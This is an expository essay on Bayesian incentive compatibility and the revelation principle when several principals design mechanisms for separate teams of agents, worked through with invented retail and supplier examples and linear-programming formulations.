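# Bayesian incentive compatibility when several principals design mechanisms at once

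## Principals, agents and mechanisms: the setting

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not. The rule-writer is the principal, the people under the rules are agents, and the rules the principal commits to are a mechanism. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if each agent, given their beliefs about everyone else, does best by reporting their private information truthfully and then following the instruction they receive. Most of the theory deals with a single principal. When several principals each write rules for their own agents, and all the agents are in the same market, an agent's incentive to tell the truth can depend on another principal's rules.

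### Two manufacturers and two retailers

Two manufacturers with competing brands might each sell through their own exclusive retailer in the same town. Each retailer has private information, such as its selling costs, that its manufacturer lacks. Martimort (1996), in *Exclusive Dealing, Common Agency, and Multiprincipals Incentive Theory*, analysed markets of this kind with wholesale contracts that stay secret from the rival. Piccolo (2011), in *Communicating Vertical Hierarchies*, used the same structure, in which two principals affect each other through their production and each has an exclusive agent with private information about costs.

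An example with invented numbers shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose that each retailer's cost is either $2 or $4 a case, with equal probability, and that the market price is $20 minus the total number of cases the two retailers sell. Manufacturer 1 asks retailer 1 to report its cost. If it reports low cost, it gets 6 cases for a fee of $25, and if it reports high cost, it gets 4 cases for $20. If manufacturer 2 uses the same contract and its retailer is honest, retailer 1 expects the rival to sell 5 cases on average. A low-cost retailer 1 then earns $17 on average by telling the truth and $16 by claiming high cost, so the contract gives it a reason to report honestly.

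Now suppose manufacturer 2 uses a more aggressive contract, which puts either 7 or 5 cases on the market, 6 on average. Manufacturer 1's contract and its retailer's costs are unchanged. But the low-cost retailer now earns $11 from reporting honestly and $12 from lying, because the two extra cases that come with an honest report sell for less in a crowded market, while the extra $5 in fees is unchanged. A high-cost retailer prefers honesty in both situations. Manufacturer 1's contract is therefore incentive compatible against one of manufacturer 2's contracts but not the other.

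A team is a principal together with the agents who report only to it. Some authors call this a "corporation" or "hierarchy". Retailing is the most convenient example, but Roberson (2026), in *Interacting Principal-Agent Games*, also has in mind supply chains and teams that compete for a prize and must decide how to share it among their members.

### What agents know, what they do, and what a principal can promise

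In the theory, an agent's type represents everything it privately knows. The idea comes from John Harsanyi's 1967 work on games in which players have different information. In the example, a retailer's type is its cost. Everyone shares a common prior, a probability distribution over all combinations of types, and each agent updates that prior once it learns its own type. If the two retailers' costs are independent, retailer 1 learns nothing about the other's cost from its own. If both hire the same trucking firm, a retailer that finds its own costs high will suspect that its rival's are high too. An agent can therefore learn about the other team from its own type, and it will use that information when deciding what to report.

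Agents may also take private actions, which the principal cannot monitor, such as how hard the retailer promotes the brand. The principal's own decision, here the number of cases and the fee, is enforceable, meaning that it happens as the mechanism prescribes. The standard term for the difficulty of getting people to share information honestly is adverse selection, and for the difficulty of getting them to carry out hidden actions as planned, it is moral hazard. Myerson (2007) uses the terms this way in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, and calls a plan incentive compatible when honesty and obedience together form an equilibrium.

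The theory has to assume that a principal can bind itself to the rule before it hears any reports. In the first version of the example, the honest low-cost retailer sells 6 cases at an average margin of $7, for a total of $42, and pays the manufacturer $25. Once the manufacturer hears "low cost", it would like to drop the contract and charge close to $42. A retailer that expected this would not report "low cost".

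An agent's strategy specifies what it will do for each type it might have. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every agent's strategy is best in expectation for each of its types, given the prior and the other agents' strategies. A strategy that is best in expectation can still turn out worse than an alternative. Against the original rival contract, the honest low-cost retailer earns $23 when the rival sells 4 cases and $11 when the rival sells 6, and in the second case a lie would have earned it $12. The retailer may then regret its honesty, but honesty is still its best choice when it reports, because it does not yet know how many cases the rival will sell. Myerson's *Bayesian Equilibrium and Incentive-Compatibility* presents Bayesian equilibrium as the solution concept for players who cannot communicate and Bayesian incentive compatibility as the one for players who can.

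### Mechanisms, lotteries and the revelation principle

In a direct mechanism, each agent privately reports a type to the principal, who then makes its own decision and privately recommends an action to each agent. For team j, m<sub>j</sub>(d<sub>j</sub> | t<sub>j</sub>) is the probability of the decision and recommendations d<sub>j</sub> when the team's agents report the types t<sub>j</sub>, and m<sub>-j</sub> denotes the mechanisms of all the other teams. In a general mechanism, agents may send any kind of report, perhaps from a richer set than their types, and the principal may send back any kind of message.

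The probabilities in that definition help determine whether an agent gains by lying, as an example from Myerson's lecture shows. A seller values an object at $0 or $80, a buyer values it at $100 or $20, and all four combinations are equally likely. A mediator proposes a price halfway between the two reported values whenever the buyer's is higher. A seller with value $0 who reports it honestly gets $10 from a low-value buyer or $50 from a high-value one, which is $30 on average. By claiming $80, the same seller loses the sale to the low-value buyer but gets $90 from the high-value one, which is $45 on average. So the seller lies, and a buyer who values the object at $100 has the same incentive to claim $20.

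Myerson's repair uses a lottery. Two eager traders, a $0 seller and a $100 buyer, always trade at $50. If only one of them is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at $20 when the seller is eager and at $80 when the buyer is. The $0 seller now expects $33.33 whether honest or not, so honesty is an equilibrium. If trade were certain at the same prices, the seller would expect $35 from honesty and $40 from lying. The mediator must therefore be able to commit to refusing one in six of the good trades in which only one trader is eager.

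Lotteries over recommendations help for a different reason. In his introduction to Bayesian games, Myerson adapts an example of Robert Aumann's in which two players each choose between two actions, x and y. If both choose x, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose y, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 5. If player 1 chooses y and player 2 chooses x, they get 4 each, and in the remaining case they get nothing. An agreement to play for 4 each would fail because player 1 would switch to x. A mediator can do better by picking one of the three paying outcomes at random, each with probability one third, and telling each player only which action to take. When player 1 hears "y", player 2 is equally likely to have heard "x" or "y". Both of player 1's actions are then worth 2.5, so player 1 has no reason to disobey. Neither player can gain by disobeying any of the other recommendations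 either. Each player expects 3.33, compared with 3 from a public coin toss between the two equilibria in which the players choose the same action. The gain depends on each player not knowing what the other heard.

With so many possible mechanisms, the search for a good one looks hopeless. The revelation principle is the theorem that makes it manageable. For a single principal it runs as follows. Take any mechanism whatever, however elaborate its reports and messages, and any equilibrium that the agents might play in it, lies and disobedience included. Some direct mechanism then produces the same outcome for every combination of types, and truth and obedience are an equilibrium in it. A principal who wants the best achievable result can therefore confine the search to incentive-compatible direct mechanisms. (The theorem guarantees that truth and obedience are an equilibrium. It does not guarantee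 that they are the only one.)

Several economists found the result independently in the 1970s, building on work by Allan Gibbard and Aumann. Myerson lists the discoverers as himself, Bengt Holmström, Robert Rosenthal and two groups of co-authors. Textbooks usually begin with the case where agents only send reports. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present that version, then refer to more general formulations, such as Myerson's, in which agents also take actions. The version with actions is the one that carries over to teams.

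### The order of play with several teams

Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024), in *Interacting mechanisms*, spell out the full game that the principals and all their agents play:

1. Every principal chooses a mechanism for its own team. The principals choose simultaneously, and each agent sees only its own principal's mechanism.
2. Nature draws all the types from the common prior, and each agent privately learns its own.
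3. Each agent sends a private report to its own principal.
4. In each team, the mechanism converts the reports into a decision by the principal and a private message to each agent, using a lottery where the rule calls for one.
5. Each agent chooses its action.

Each principal's and agent's payoff may depend on all the types and actions in every team. The teams affect each other only through these payoffs, since no agent communicates with a rival principal. Roberson's version of the game has nearly the same stages, except that members of a team see the principal's decision (how it will share out the prize, for instance) before they act. In the game that Forges and colleagues describe, agents see only their private messages before acting.

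The privacy of the reports in the third step matters because what an agent knows when it reports affects its incentive to be honest. In the repaired trading example, a $0 seller who learned that the buyer had reported a value of $100 would claim $80, because a five-in-six chance of getting $80 is worth about $67 and honesty would bring only $50.

The same goes for the baseline assumption in the first step, that agents see only their own principal's mechanism. It suits secret wholesale contracts and, more generally, firms whose internal pay schemes outsiders cannot see. In the retail example, it means that if manufacturer 2 quietly switched to the aggressive contract, retailer 1 would not notice and would go on reporting as before. Retailer 1's report depends on the contract it expects manufacturer 2 to use, and in equilibrium that expectation is correct. The $17 and the $11 therefore belong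 to two different equilibrium conjectures, rather than to the periods before and after a switch.

Secrecy also simplifies the theory. Forges and colleagues point out that an agent that has seen nothing of the rival's mechanism has only its type to report, so a principal needs to ask only for types. They say the secrecy assumption avoids the main obstacles to using the revelation principle when principals compete for agents.

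### Two lines of research

The model of separate teams comes from Myerson (1982), *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*. Most of the article concerns one principal, and economists mostly remember it for its general revelation principle, which covers both private information and private actions. The fourth section, "Equilibria among Several Principals", considers several such problems that affect one another. Myerson defines an equilibrium among principals and gives an example in which none exists. The teams already exist when play begins. An agent may have an outside option but cannot choose a different principal, so Forges and colleagues describe the principals as interacting without competing.

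B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston began a separate line of work a few years later. In *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1985), firms independently hand part of their marketing to the same agent, and there is an equilibrium in which prices are exactly as if the firms had colluded. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) gives the general treatment. Common agency is their name for any situation in which one agent's action affects several principals who want different things from it. It is delegated when the principals choose to share the agent, as manufacturers do when they use the same broker. Merchandise agents and brokers handled over $85 billion of the $695 billion in American wholesale trade in the 1972 census. Common agency is intrinsic when the agent simply happens to be the one who decides, like a firm that pays tax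 to both a state and the federal government. In the 1986 model, the agent's action is hidden, so the principals simultaneously offer payments that depend on the observed result. The agent sees all the offers and cares only about their total. Each principal can therefore cancel what the others have offered and put its own preferred scheme in place, but in equilibrium none of them wants to.

With separate teams, the principals affect one another through the market. Manufacturer 2's contract matters to retailer 1 because it changes the price at which retailer 1 sells. With a shared agent, they also interact through the agent itself. A single retailer that stocks both brands holds both contracts and can tell the two manufacturers different things. When it deals with manufacturer 1, it also knows what manufacturer 2 has offered, which a report of its costs would not reveal. The theory of shared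 agents therefore relies more on menus of contracts than on reported types. In Martimort's model, the manufacturers choose between the two structures by using either exclusive retailers or a common one, and their preference depends on how severe the adverse selection is and on whether the two brands are substitutes or complements.

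## When truth and obedience are an equilibrium inside a team

Retailer 1's contract gave it a reason to be honest when manufacturer 2 offered one of its contracts and to lie when manufacturer 2 offered the other. To sort mechanisms this way, we need an expression for what an agent expects to earn from every lie and every act of disobedience open to it, and that expression must include the rivals' mechanisms.

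### A large order and a rival who may be aggressive

In an invented example, a supplier has one agent, whose local demand is either strong (the high type) or weak (the low type). The supplier sends either a small order or a large one, and the agent takes no hidden action. A small order is worth 1 to either type. A large order is worth -1 to the low type. To the high type, it is worth 3 if the rival team is passive and -1 if the rival team is aggressive, for instance because it cuts its prices. Under its mechanism, the supplier sends a large order if the agent reports "high" and a small one if the agent reports "low".

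Let q be the probability that the rival is aggressive. A high-type agent expects 3(1 - q) - q, or 3 - 4q, if it reports honestly, and gets 1 for certain if it claims to be low. At q = 1/4, it expects 2 from honesty and 1 from lying, so it tells the truth. At q = 3/4, it expects 0 from honesty and still gets 1 from lying, so it lies. A low-type agent is honest in both cases because it gets 1 from the truth and -1 from a lie. The mechanism that sends large orders only to high types is therefore incentive compatible at q = 1/4 but not at q = 3/4.

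### An agent's expected payoff

The general expression has the same structure. For an agent i in team j, t<sub>i</sub> is the agent's own type, s is its teammates' types, and t<sub>-j</sub> is the types of everyone in the other teams. As before, d<sub>j</sub> is the principal's decision together with its recommendations.

The agent chooses a report r, true or false, and a plan δ, which specifies the action δ(d<sub>i</sub>) it will take after each recommendation d<sub>i</sub>. If everyone else in every team is truthful and obedient, its expected payoff in the model of Forges and colleagues is

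U<sub>i</sub>(r, δ | t<sub>i</sub>) = Σ p(s, t<sub>-j</sub> | t<sub>i</sub>) × m<sub>j</sub>(d<sub>j</sub> | r, s) × m<sub>-j</sub>(d<sub>-j</sub> | t<sub>-j</sub>) × u<sub>i</sub>,

where the sum runs over all the teammates' types, the rivals' types, and the decisions and recommendations in every team.

The factor p(s, t<sub>-j</sub> | t<sub>i</sub>) is the agent's belief about everyone else's types given its own type. This belief depends on the agent's true type even when the agent lies, because lying to the principal doesn't change what the agent knows. The report r enters only through m<sub>j</sub>(d<sub>j</sub> | r, s), the probability of each decision and set of recommendations in the agent's own team.

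The factor m<sub>-j</sub>(d<sub>-j</sub> | t<sub>-j</sub>) is the probability that the rivals' mechanisms produce d<sub>-j</sub> when their own agents report honestly. With several rival teams, it is the product of their probabilities. It does not contain r or δ because agent i does not communicate with the rivals and the rivals do not see agent i's action. The term u<sub>i</sub> is agent i's payoff at the true types when it takes the action δ(d<sub>i</sub>) instead of the recommended one.

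A mechanism m<sub>j</sub> is incentive compatible given the rivals' mechanisms m<sub>-j</sub> if

U<sub>i</sub>(t<sub>i</sub>, obey | t<sub>i</sub>) ≥ U<sub>i</sub>(r, δ | t<sub>i</sub>)

for every agent i in the team, every true type t<sub>i</sub>, every report r and every plan δ, where "obey" is the plan of always taking the recommended action. The set of all mechanisms that satisfy these inequalities is F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>).

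The agent does not know its rivals' types, and even if it did, it would not know how their lotteries will come out. The formula averages over both uncertainties. In the large-order example, q = 1/4 could mean that the rival principal randomises, or that it becomes aggressive whenever its own agent reports "high", which happens a quarter of the time. If the two agents' types are independent, the difference does not matter to the supplier's agent.

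If the types are correlated, an agent's own type can change how likely it thinks the rival is to be aggressive. Suppose the rival is aggressive exactly when its agent is a high type. Both agents are high types with probability 3/16, each is the only high type with probability 1/16, and both are low types with probability 11/16. The rival is then aggressive a quarter of the time overall. But a high-type agent, who occurs with probability 1/4, puts probability 3/4 on the rival's agent also being high. It expects a payoff of 0 from honesty and 1 from lying, so it lies. Using the overall frequency of aggression would lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that the mechanism works.

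### Folding the rivals into the payoffs

While the rivals' mechanisms stay fixed, the agent can do the averaging over rivals in advance. For each decision d<sub>j</sub> and each combination of types t<sub>j</sub> in its own team, define the modified payoff

v<sub>i</sub>(d<sub>j</sub>, t<sub>j</sub>) = Σ p(t<sub>-j</sub> | t<sub>j</sub>) × m<sub>-j</sub>(d<sub>-j</sub> | t<sub>-j</sub>) × u<sub>i</sub>,

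where the sum now runs only over the rivals' types and decisions. In the large-order example, the high type's modified payoff from a large order is 3 - 4q. In the retail example, where the rival sells 5 cases on average, a retailer that sells x cases at cost c for a fee f has the modified payoff x(15 - x - c) - f. Against the aggressive contract the 15 becomes 14. Everything in manufacturer 2's contract that matters to retailer 1 is in that one number, because the retailer's profit is linear in the rival's sales. A retailer that disliked risk would also care how widely those sales vary.

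The belief inside v<sub>i</sub> is conditional on the types of the whole team, although agent i knows only its own. This causes no difficulty, because the agent still has to average over its teammates. The probability of a combination of teammates' and rivals' types is the probability of the teammates' types, given the agent's own, times the probability of the rivals' types, given the whole team's. The agent's expected payoff then becomes

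U<sub>i</sub>(r, δ | t<sub>i</sub>) = Σ p(s | t<sub>i</sub>) × m<sub>j</sub>(d<sub>j</sub> | r, s) × v<sub>i</sub>,

again with δ(d<sub>i</sub>) in place of d<sub>i</sub>. Only the team's own types and decisions are left in the sum. The agents of team j are in an ordinary Bayesian game with the payoffs v<sub>i</sub>, and someone who received those payoffs without hearing of any rivals could check the mechanism by the usual single-principal test. If a rival changes its mechanism, however, the payoffs change and the check has to start again.

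The modified payoff also accounts for what an agent can learn from its recommendation. The recommendation depends on teammates' reports, so if teammates' types are correlated with the rivals' types, an agent who hears "promote heavily" may infer something about what the other team will do. It will consider this when deciding whether to obey.

When each agent has only one possible type, agents have nothing to report, so the constraints only require obedience. Myerson shows that, for a single group of players, these constraints are exactly the conditions for Aumann's correlated equilibrium. The mediator's lottery over the actions x and y was an example of such an equilibrium.

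### Counting the constraints

If types and actions are finite in number, so are the reports and plans, and the definition is a finite list of inequalities. Each is linear in the probabilities that make up m<sub>j</sub>. In the large-order example, let x be the probability of a large order after "high" and y the probability after "low". At q = 1/4 the high type is honest if

2x + (1 - x) ≥ 2y + (1 - y).

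At q = 3/4 each 2 becomes a 0. The rivals' mechanisms determine the coefficients, and team j's principal chooses the probabilities.

The list can be long, because an agent with three actions can respond to each of three recommendations in three ways, which gives 27 possible plans, and an agent with ten actions has ten billion. But what the agent does after one recommendation has no effect on its payoff after another, so the principal needs to check only the best response to each recommendation separately. Gan, Han and colleagues (2022) write the constraint this way for one principal and one agent in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, with the agent's best action inside the sum over recommendations. For an agent with two types and ten actions, about 400 linear inequalities then cover all ten billion plans. The principal's expected payoff is linear in the same probabilities, so finding its best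 mechanism when its rivals' mechanisms are fixed is a linear programme, which computers solve routinely.

Applying this shortcut to teams takes care because the agent's best action cannot depend on anything the agent does not see, such as what a rival does. In the model of Gan and colleagues, the agent sees the principal's decision before it acts, so its best action can depend on that decision. Suppose that in the large-order example the agent chose the size of the order itself, and that q is 1/4. If the high type could choose the best size for each kind of rival, it would get 3 against a passive rival and 1 against an aggressive one, which is 2.5 on average. But it has to choose before it knows which rival it faces, so the best it can do is 2, by always taking the large order. A constraint that used 2.5 would reject a mechanism that works.

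Roberson allows for a continuum of types, which creates infinitely many inequalities. He requires honesty and obedience to be best for all types except a set with probability zero. He also ignores deviations to a set of reports that honest agents would send with probability zero. He shows that the principal can prevent agents from exploiting these reports by treating each one exactly like some ordinary report. Honest agents almost never send them, so this doesn't change the outcome when everyone is truthful.

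### Lying and disobeying together

The definition covers every combination of report and plan because an agent may gain by lying and disobeying together, even when an obedient agent has no reason to lie and an honest agent has no reason to disobey. Checking for lying and disobedience separately would be simpler but would miss such cases, as a small example shows.

An agent has type α or type β and privately chooses action a or b. Type α gets 2 from a and 0 from b, and type β gets 0 from a and 2 from b. The principal recommends a after the report "α" and b after "β", and pays the agent 1 whenever it reports "β". Type α then has four options:

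| What type α does | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Tells the truth and obeys | 2 |
| Tells the truth and plays b | 0 |
| Claims to be β and obeys | 1 |
| Claims to be β and plays a | 3 |

Type α's payoff falls by 1 if it only lies and by 2 if it only disobeys, but rises by 1 if it does both, which is called a double deviation. Lying earns the agent the payment, and disobeying lets the agent avoid the action that would have made lying unattractive.

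Any payment of up to 2 for reporting "β" would pass separate checks for lying and disobedience. Once the test includes double deviations, the principal cannot pay anything extra, because a type α agent can report "β", collect the payment and then play a. If the principal could see the action and pay only when the agent plays b, a payment of 1 would be harmless, since type α would get 2 from telling the truth and at most 2 from lying.

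Employment contracts raise the same problem. In *Who and How?*, Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025) study a worker who privately knows their own productivity, picks a contract from a menu, and then privately chooses an effort that affects the distribution of output. They point out that truth-telling and obedience, taken separately, are necessary for incentive compatibility but not generally sufficient. They therefore specify an effort for every combination of true and reported type, including the effort a worker would choose after picking a contract meant for another type. This lets them state exactly which menus are incentive compatible.

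In one of their cases, the worker is risk-neutral and finds it harder to produce a spread-out distribution of output than a certain output with the same average. Each contract in the best menu then sets a fixed output target and pays a bonus for reaching it. The principal can detect any departure from the prescribed effort by looking at output, as when the principal can see whether the agent plays b, so only the worker's private knowledge of their productivity still reduces the principal's payoff.

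Double deviations also arise among competing firms. Bonatti, Dahleh and Horel (2023), in *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination*, model a platform that asks the firms in a market for private information, such as their costs, and sells each of them a recommended action. When the firms compete on quantity, each would like to understate its cost so that the platform recommends lower quantities to its competitors, and then correct for the lie when it produces. In their model, a firm with a cost of $4 that claims $2 does best by producing two units less than the platform recommends, whatever the recommendation is.

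The lie is profitable because a single platform advises all the firms. With separate teams, a retailer that understates its cost changes its own manufacturer's behaviour but not the other manufacturer's, so any gain from a double deviation has to come from inside the team. Rivals' mechanisms still help determine the payoff from each action. In the α and β example, the payoffs of 2 and 0 could be averages over what a rival might do.

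### Honesty whatever the rival does

At q = 1/4, the honest high-type agent in the large-order example expects a payoff of 2, but a quarter of the time it gets -1 when a lie would have earned it 1. Bayesian incentive compatibility allows this, as it did for the low-cost retailer, but dominant-strategy incentive compatibility does not. *Wherefore BIC = DIC?* (Whitmeyer, 2026) defines the stricter standard as requiring honesty to be best for every set of reports the other agents might make, not only on average. If the rival's agent can trigger aggression by reporting "high", the mechanism that sends large orders to high types fails this standard at any q.

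A mechanism that always sends everyone a small order passes the incentive compatibility test, since reports then make no difference. Roberson assumes that every team has a fallback of roughly this kind, a team decision under which no agent would gain by changing its own action, whatever the types are and whatever the other teams do. A principal who always prescribes the fallback therefore has a mechanism that is incentive compatible against all rivals, though it may not be very profitable.

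According to *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025), dominant-strategy mechanisms are strategically simpler and remain reliable when agents' beliefs change. With such a mechanism, an agent who cannot see the rival's mechanism would no longer have to guess q. It would be convenient if a principal could always find a dominant-strategy version of a Bayesian mechanism that left everyone as well off in expectation.

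Whitmeyer works out when this is possible for a single designer, independent types and agents who can make and receive payments. The replacement must give each type the same expected payoff and produce the same expected total surplus. Such a replacement exists in every environment if and only if the payoff of type t from outcome x, before payments, has the form M(t)f(x) + m(t) + g(x). An agent's type then affects how the agent compares outcomes only through the single number M(t). The condition always holds when there are only two types or only two outcomes. With at least three of each, almost all payoff functions violate it, and for each one that does, there is an environment in which some Bayesian mechanism has no such replacement.

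The large-order example has only two types, so a single designer in charge of both teams could make the replacement. Suppose payoffs are in dollars, types are independent, and the rival is aggressive exactly when its agent reports "high", which happens a quarter of the time. The designer could add $2 to a large order when the rival is aggressive and charge $0.67 for it when the rival is passive. These payments average zero, so an honest high type still expects $2. It now gets $1 against an aggressive rival and $2.33 against a passive one, which is never worse than the $1 it would get by lying. A low type that claimed to be high would get $1 against an aggressive rival and -$1.67 against a passive one, so it never gains by lying either.

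This does not help the supplier, because its payments would have to depend on what the rival does, and in the model of separate teams a principal's decision can depend only on its own agents' reports. A real supplier might later observe the rival's prices and tie its payments to them, but the model doesn't allow that. In the model, a supplier that wants to send large orders only to high types has to rely on what its agent believes about the rival.

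### What the agent has to believe about the rivals

An agent has to form an expectation only about how the rivals' mechanisms affect the modified payoff. In the large-order example, the high-type agent can decide what to report if it knows q, even without knowing how the rival makes its decisions.

The agent also has to expect the rivals' agents to be truthful and obedient. Suppose that the rival's mechanism makes it aggressive after the report "high", and that its agent is a high type a quarter of the time. If that agent gains by always reporting "high", the rival is always aggressive, and a calculation that uses q = 1/4 predicts the rival's behaviour incorrectly. For the predictions to be consistent, m<sub>1</sub> has to be incentive compatible given m<sub>2</sub>, and m<sub>2</sub> given m<sub>1</sub>. Forges and colleagues show that at least one such pair always exists when there are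 finitely many types and actions. Neither mechanism in the pair need be the best its principal could choose.

It is harder to say what an agent should believe when its own principal makes an unexpected offer. Suppose everyone expected the supplier to send only small orders, but it offers large orders to high types. The agent might conclude that the supplier has learned that the rival is passive. The agent's estimate of q would then depend on the supplier's offer, so the rivals' mechanisms alone would no longer determine which of the supplier's mechanisms are incentive compatible.

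Forges and colleagues exclude this inference with Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's principle of "no signaling what you don't know". The supplier has not seen its rivals' mechanisms either, so its offer cannot reveal anything about them. Whatever it offers, its agents still believe that the rivals have chosen the mechanisms everyone expected and that the rivals' agents are behaving as before. Roberson notes that Myerson's original formulation implicitly relies on the same beliefs. These beliefs are reasonable if the principals choose at the same time and in secret, but they would be much harder to defend in a trade where suppliers hear about one another's contracts before their agents do.

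## The revelation principle inside one team, with the rivals held fixed

As long as the rivals' mechanisms stay fixed, a principal cannot get an outcome outside F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>) by using an indirect mechanism. This holds whether a manufacturer lets its retailers bid for stock, asks them for sales forecasts instead of costs, or haggles with them over several rounds.

A general mechanism is a rule γ that, for every combination of reports, gives the probability of each decision and set of messages. Haggling also fits this description if we count an agent's complete plan for what to say in each round as a single report, as Gerardi and Myerson (2005) do in *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication*.

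The agents of team j then play a game in which they learn their types, send reports, receive messages and act. They receive the modified payoffs v<sub>i</sub>, which average over the rivals. An outcome of this game gives, for each combination of the team's types, the probability of each decision and set of actions. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. For agents with types, this is equivalent to the Bayesian equilibrium defined earlier.

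With the rivals' mechanisms fixed and their agents truthful and obedient, F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>) is exactly the set of outcomes that the principal can achieve in some Nash equilibrium of some general mechanism. This equality is the revelation principle for a team. Myerson's 1982 article states only what it implies for the principal's best mechanism, but Forges and colleagues point out that the article's proof establishes the whole equality.

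### The simulation argument

Half of the equality is immediate. If m<sub>j</sub> belongs to F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>), the principal can run m<sub>j</sub> directly. Truth and obedience then form an equilibrium whose outcome is m<sub>j</sub>.

For the other half, start from any general mechanism and any equilibrium of it. Let ρ<sub>i</sub>(r<sub>i</sub> | t<sub>i</sub>) be the probability that agent i sends the report r<sub>i</sub> when its type is t<sub>i</sub>. Let σ<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub> | t<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>i</sub>, n<sub>i</sub>) be the probability that it takes action a<sub>i</sub> after sending that report and receiving the message n<sub>i</sub>. The principal can replace the old mechanism with a direct one that works as follows:

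1. Each agent privately reports a type.
2. For each agent, the principal uses ρ<sub>i</sub> to draw the report that an agent of the stated type would have sent in the old equilibrium.
3. The principal applies the old rule γ to these simulated reports. It carries out the resulting decision but keeps the messages to itself.
4. For each agent, the principal uses σ<sub>i</sub> to draw the action that an agent of the stated type would have taken after that report and message. It privately recommends this action.

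Written as a formula, the new mechanism is

m<sub>j</sub>(d<sub>j</sub> | t<sub>j</sub>) = Σ [Π ρ<sub>i</sub>(r<sub>i</sub> | t<sub>i</sub>)] × γ(d<sub>0</sub>, n | r) × [Π σ<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub> | t<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>i</sub>, n<sub>i</sub>)],

where d<sub>j</sub> consists of the principal's decision d<sub>0</sub> and the recommended actions a<sub>i</sub>, the products run over the team's agents, and the sum runs over all reports r and messages n.

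If everyone is truthful and obedient, each combination of decision and actions is as likely as it was in the old mechanism. We must still check that no agent gains by deviating. Suppose an agent of type t claims to be type t′ and plays δ(a) when it is told to play a. In the old mechanism, it could have sent a report as type t′ would, waited for the message, worked out the action a that type t′ would take, and played δ(a). The two deviations produce the same decisions and actions with the same probabilities, so they earn the same payoff. Since the agents were in equilibrium in the old mechanism, the deviation wasn't profitable there, so it isn't profitable in the new one.

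The agent also has fewer ways to deviate. In the old mechanism, it saw its message before acting. Now it sees only a recommended action, so it can't respond to details of the message that the recommendation leaves out.

The argument compares payoffs in two games and requires v<sub>i</sub> to be the same in both. This holds because the rivals' agents do not see the change of mechanism and so cannot react to it.

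The direct mechanism that simulates manufacturer 1's contract depends on which contract manufacturer 2 offers. If manufacturer 2 offers its aggressive contract, the low-cost retailer claims high cost, so both types get 4 cases for $20. The simulation turns this into a direct mechanism in which the retailer reports its cost and gets 4 cases for $20 whatever it says, so it has no reason to lie. If manufacturer 2 offers its milder contract, the retailer is already honest, and the simulation returns the original contract.

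### The best reply as a linear programme

A principal looking for the best reply to m<sub>-j</sub> can now confine its search to F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>). When there are finitely many types and actions, this set is nonempty, closed, bounded and convex, so it contains a best mechanism.

The unknowns in the search are the probabilities m<sub>j</sub>(d<sub>j</sub> | t<sub>j</sub>). In a team with two agents, each with two types and three actions, and a principal with two possible decisions, there are 72 of them. The principal maximises

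Σ p(t) × m<sub>j</sub>(d<sub>j</sub> | t<sub>j</sub>) × m<sub>-j</sub>(d<sub>-j</sub> | t<sub>-j</sub>) × (its payoff)

subject to the incentive constraints and the requirement that the probabilities for each combination of types add up to one. The programme is linear only because the rivals' probabilities are constants. If an analyst tried to choose both teams' mechanisms at once, the expression would contain products of unknowns.

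The large-order example becomes a small programme of this kind if the supplier can also send nothing, which is worth 0 to either type. Suppose the rival is aggressive with probability q = 5/8. A large order is then worth 3 - 4q = 0.5 to the high type and, as before, -1 to the low type, while a small order is worth 1 to both. The two types are equally likely. The supplier earns 10 from a large order to a high type, nothing from a large order to a low type, and 2 from any small order. Let x<sub>L</sub> and x<sub>S</sub> be the probabilities of a large and a small order after the report "high", and y<sub>L</sub> and y<sub>S</sub> the probabilities after "low". The supplier maximises

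½(10x<sub>L</sub> + 2x<sub>S</sub>) + ½(2y<sub>S</sub>)

subject to

0.5x<sub>L</sub> + x<sub>S</sub> ≥ 0.5y<sub>L</sub> + y<sub>S</sub> (the high type is honest),

y<sub>S</sub> - y<sub>L</sub> ≥ x<sub>S</sub> - x<sub>L</sub> (the low type is honest).

The solution is x<sub>L</sub> = 1 and y<sub>S</sub> = ½. The supplier always sends a large order after "high", and after "low" it sends a small order or nothing with equal probability. It earns 5.5 on average. If it always sent a small order after "low", the high type would claim to be low. Without a lottery, it could earn at most 5, for instance by sending nothing after "low". As in Myerson's trading example, the principal has to refuse some deals that would benefit both sides. If q rose to 11/16, the large order would be worth only 0.25 to the high type, and the supplier could send small orders to low types only a quarter of the time.

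Payments can take any value, so a principal often has infinitely many possible decisions and infinitely many unknown probabilities. Gan and colleagues handle this case for one principal and one agent. They assume that the principal chooses from a closed convex set, that the agent's payoff is linear in that choice, and that the principal likes the average of two choices at least as much as a lottery between them. They show that the principal then needs at most one choice for each pair of a reported type and a recommended action.

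Suppose the principal draws its choice by lottery and recommends the same action whatever the result. If it used the average choice instead, an obedient agent would get the same payoff as before. A disobedient agent would get no more than before, since it could no longer adapt its action to the result of the lottery. The principal would do at least as well.

The resulting problem still contains products of each recommendation's probability and the choice that goes with it. Gan and colleagues treat each product as a single unknown, which turns the problem into a convex programme that a computer can solve efficiently. When payments have no upper limit, there may be no best mechanism, because the principal can keep gaining by making a payment larger and rarer. Their method then finds a mechanism that brings the principal's payoff as close as desired to its least upper bound. *Existence of Optimal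 Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems* (Kadan, Reny and Swinkels, 2017) gives general conditions under which an optimal mechanism exists, and its argument depends on allowing the principal to randomise.

### Correlated and communication equilibrium

Suppose the principal makes no decisions and can only pass messages to its agents. If the agents have no private information, a mechanism is just a set of private signals, which may be correlated. An equilibrium that the agents play using these signals is a correlated equilibrium. By the revelation principle, the principal can produce every correlated equilibrium by privately recommending an action to each agent.

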